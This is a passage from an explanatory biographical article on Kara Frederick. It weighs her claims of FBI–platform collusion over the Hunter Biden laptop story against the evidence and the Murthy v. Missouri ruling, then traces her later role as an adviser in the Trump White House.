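At the same hearing, Frederick said that private companies can violate Americans' "God-given rights" as easily as the government can, and that the two often act together. She returned to this point in The Daily Signal in October 2024, alleging that the FBI had worked with Facebook and Twitter in 2020 to suppress a New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptop, and warning that it could happen again. She cited Terry Doughty, a federal judge in Louisiana who had ordered many federal officials in July 2023 to stop pressing platforms to remove lawful posts.

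Facebook did limit the story's spread while waiting for fact-checkers, and Twitter blocked links to it. The FBI had warned companies to expect leaks of hacked material before the election, although it had held the laptop since December 2019 and had reason to know that its contents were not a Russian forgery. In August 2024, Mark Zuckerberg told the House Judiciary Committee that the FBI had warned Facebook about a possible Russian operation involving the Biden family and that Facebook should not have demoted the story.

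The evidence supports a serious complaint about the FBI's conduct, but Frederick's wording goes further than the evidence, because a misleading warning is different from a joint effort to suppress a news story. Former Twitter executives told a House committee in 2023 that the company had made its own decision, without a government order. In his letter, Zuckerberg described a warning followed by a decision at Facebook, and did not mention an FBI request to limit the article.

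The case before Doughty reached the Supreme Court as *Murthy v. Missouri*. An appeals court had narrowed his order, and in June 2024 the justices overturned it by six votes to three. The majority held that the states and individuals who sued had no standing because they had not shown that particular officials caused particular restrictions or were likely to do so again. Justice Amy Coney Barrett noted in the majority opinion that platforms had begun restricting such posts before many of the contacts with officials and had often used their own judgment. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the dissenters, thought that White House officials had coerced Facebook over posts about COVID-19.

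The majority did not decide whether the government had violated the First Amendment. Frederick therefore had a point when she said in July that the Court had "kicked the can" down the road, according to a Fox News headline in the National Security Institute's list. In May, the Court had already stated in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* that officials may criticize speech and try to persuade companies, but may not coerce them into punishing or suppressing it on the government's behalf. The difficult part of Frederick's complaint is proving coercion in a particular case.

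Her earlier positions make the complaint harder to defend. At CNAS she proposed that company and intelligence analysts work side by side against foreign disinformation, and she praised Facebook for demoting stories that fact-checkers rated false. The FBI's meetings with platforms before the 2020 election were a looser version of that cooperation. The laptop story shows how such cooperation can go wrong, and Frederick could reasonably have changed her mind because of it.

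### The White House

Frederick did paid work for the Trump-Vance transition, according to ProPublica's copy of her disclosure. In January 2025, she left Heritage and joined the White House as senior policy advisor to "the Deputy Chief of Staff". The White House had several deputy chiefs of staff, so that description is ambiguous.

The White House's (2025) annual staff report to Congress listed Frederick as a special assistant to the president and senior advisor to the deputy chief of staff for policy as of July 1, 2025. The deputy chief of staff for policy was Stephen Miller, according to Axios' *Here are the highest paid White House staffers* (2025). Special assistants to the president rank below assistants and deputy assistants, so her rank was senior but well below Miller's.

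Online encyclopedia pages list Frederick's portfolio as national security. That is plausible, given her background and Miller's additional role as homeland security adviser, but her official title doesn't include a subject area. She could equally have worked on technology, or on whatever Miller needed at the time.

The administration's policies reveal little about her work there. On January 20, 2025, Trump signed an order against federal pressure on platforms, which matched her complaint about the FBI. That day he also told the Justice Department not to enforce the TikTok law for 75 days, and he later extended the delay while the White House arranged a sale. Frederick had called a ban "the only viable option" less than two years earlier. No public document appears to connect her with either decision.

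Heritage's positions are no better a guide to her current views. In December 2025 Trump signed an order aimed at overriding state AI laws. A few days later, Heritage published *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* (Dorsey, 2025), which argued that blocking state laws without federal standards would let AI companies escape responsibility for harm. Frederick shared that distrust of the companies while she was at Heritage, but she does not appear to have taken a public position on this dispute.

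The July 2025 staff report is the latest firm evidence of her position. The White House published a new list of 411 names on July 1, 2026, according to Ballotpedia's *Trump White House has 411 employees, according to annual report* (2026). NOTUS's *Meet the Highest-Paid White House Staffers* (2026) reported that Miller was still in his post. Neither article mentions Frederick, but both are mainly about pay and name few staff members, so they do not show whether she was still there.
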